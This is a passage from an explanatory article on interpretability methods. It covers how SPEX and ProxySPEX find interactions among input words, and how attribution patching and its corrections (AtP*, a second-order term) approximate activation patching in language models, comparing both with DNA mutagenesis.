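In the first sentence, the single effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is −1. In the second, they add up to 4 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is 4.

### Searching for interactions among hundreds of words

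A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five words, and most programs that calculate Shapley interaction indices can handle only about 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to search for interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs without testing every group.

SPEX hides many sets of words and describes the model's outputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by +1 if an even number of the group's words remain, or by −1 if an odd number remain. The coefficient measures the model's dependence on the group. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. In the table, the "never fails" column is a single term, for the pair, with a coefficient of 1. The other column is the sum of four terms: a constant of 0.75 and terms for "superb", for "brilliant" and for the pair, each with a coefficient of −0.25.

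The search relies on most coefficients being close to zero. Kang and colleagues choose masks that combine all the coefficients into 256 sums, most of which should contain at most one large coefficient. They then shift the masks and measure again. Each shift flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words belong to its group, so the pattern of flips identifies those words. The masks follow an error-correcting code, which can recover a message despite noise, so a few unreliable measurements do not spoil the result.

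SPEX was tested on film reviews with a small classifier, DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For generated answers, the output was a measure of how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked text. On 10,000 new random masks per example, SPEX predicted the model's output up to about 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the top three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball, and negative interactions between parts of the dog, which are a sign of buffering.

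SPEX needs about 20,000 predictions for 100 inputs, which takes a lot of computation with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of predictions by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words matters, so do the smaller groups inside it. The paper checks this assumption on 20 film reviews and captioned images. When one member was dropped from each of the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest.

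ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits a series of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set. Butler and colleagues tested it on four datasets, including reviews of 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many predictions from the model. It predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear model with one weight per input. Hiding the inputs that ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than hiding LASSO's choices.

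In that last test, SPEX had too few predictions to beat LASSO on three of the four datasets. Its advantage over separate scores in the first paper therefore depended partly on having many predictions and partly on weaker baselines, since Kang and colleagues compared it mainly with SHAP, LIME and a similar method.

ProxySPEX could have difficulty detecting a pure interaction. A decision tree splits on one word at a time, and in the invented "never fails" model neither word changes the average output by itself, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the tree's fit. Real models probably respond to "fails" alone as well, so the tree could split on that word first.

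A random mask hides about half of the words. A 256-word review keeps about 128, with a standard deviation of 8, so masked reviews are almost never close to the intact one. A formula that predicts outputs well for such fragments may describe the model's response to the full text less well. Hiding the top-ranked inputs gives better evidence about that response, because it starts from the full text.

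### Replacing an activation inside the network

Researchers also want to know which attention heads or neurons in a language model produce a behaviour. They test this with activation patching, which works like mutagenesis but changes the activation of an internal component (the numbers it computes) instead of a letter in the input. They run the model on two prompts, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in and one asking the same about Beijing. They then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record how much the output changes.

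Each component takes a separate run, and a large model has a great many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a gradient. If *a* is the activation in the first run and *a′* its replacement, the estimate is

change in output ≈ Σ (*a′*ₖ − *a*ₖ) · ∂*f*/∂*a*ₖ

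where the sum runs over the numbers that make up the activation. It is the Taylor formula that approximates mutagenesis from the gradient, and it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Kramár and colleagues recommend it as a first filter, followed by exact patching of the highest-ranked components. Exact patching removes the false alarms, but it never reaches a component that the filter ranked too low.

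They found two causes of such misses. The first is saturation. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token from a query and a key, then converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing the query or key would move half of the weight to other tokens. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

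The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate the estimate each time, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 gives an estimate of 10, so the average is no longer near zero.

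With both changes the method is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. In the example shown, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Blocking layers takes an extra backward pass per layer and helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects also doesn't explain every miss. Of the three worst misses among neurons that blocking corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, but the third had no direct effect.

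### Errors that remained after AtP\*

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to the response of the rest of the network rather than to local curvature at the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with local curvature alone made it worse.

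They add the second-order term of the Taylor series instead, calculated for the whole network. If δ is the change in the activation and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the corrected estimate is

first-order estimate + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

A program can calculate this term with one extra backward pass, without building the whole matrix. For large changes, the method divides the replacement into several small steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people receives something.

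| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names in two of the models, overshoots in Pythia unless it is split into steps, and barely helps with facts. The second prompt in the fact task contained a random word, but that can't fully explain the poor result, because Zhang and Wang also used random words in a number-comparison task, where Llama's error fell from 19.5% to 6.5%. The errors for facts hardly change between one step and five, which is surprising because the estimate should converge on the true effect with enough steps. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly for five steps to approximate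 it well.

This kind of error can hide an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understated the effect more than fourfold. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

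These results don't show that the corrections in AtP\* were mistaken. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different units, and its attention correction applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into a saturating function. They also mention a 2026 study of another bias from attention, which arises because the weights in a head must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. The study's method, GIM, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang scored individual heads, although its designers intended it for the connections between components. Zhang and Wang also cite Guided-AP, which measures a few components exactly and uses those measurements to correct the estimates for the rest.

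All of these methods approximate activation patching, which changes one component at a time, so even a perfect estimate can assign zero to two heads that compensate for each other. The second-order term does not fix this, because it describes the curvature as only one component changes. Zhang and Wang point out that joint changes would add a further term for every pair. Butler and colleagues studied interactions directly by applying ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than LASSO did.

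### Where the comparison with DNA breaks down

Mutagenesis can try every change to a DNA letter, and each mutant is a molecule that someone could make. But a pixel with 256 levels in each of three colours has almost 17 million possible values. A word has tens of thousands of substitutes, and the effect depends on which one we choose. Replacing "superb" with "good" measures the effect of weakening the praise, and replacing it with "dreadful" measures the effect of reversing the verdict, but neither measures the effect of "superb" in general.

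Deleting a word avoids the choice of a replacement but produces text that nobody would write. "The acting was and the story was brilliant" is missing a word of praise and is also ungrammatical, and either change may affect a model's output. In DNA, researchers can use random letters instead of blanks, because random DNA can be a neutral background for a motif. A random string of words is not a neutral background for a sentence, so it is harder to measure a word's average effect by inserting it into many backgrounds.

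Activation patching partly avoids unnatural inputs, because both prompts can be ordinary text and the replacement is a value the model computed. But the patched run combines one component's response to Beijing with every other component's response to Barcelona, and that combination may not arise from any single prompt.

The unit of analysis is also less settled in text than in DNA, where the letter is the obvious choice. Kang and colleagues used words as the inputs for film reviews and sentences as the inputs for one of the question-answering datasets. Hiding one sentence at a time is still first-order, but each score includes all the interactions between the words in that sentence, just as removing a whole motif includes the interactions between its letters. The scores still don't show interactions between sentences, which matter in that dataset because its questions require facts from several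 sentences.
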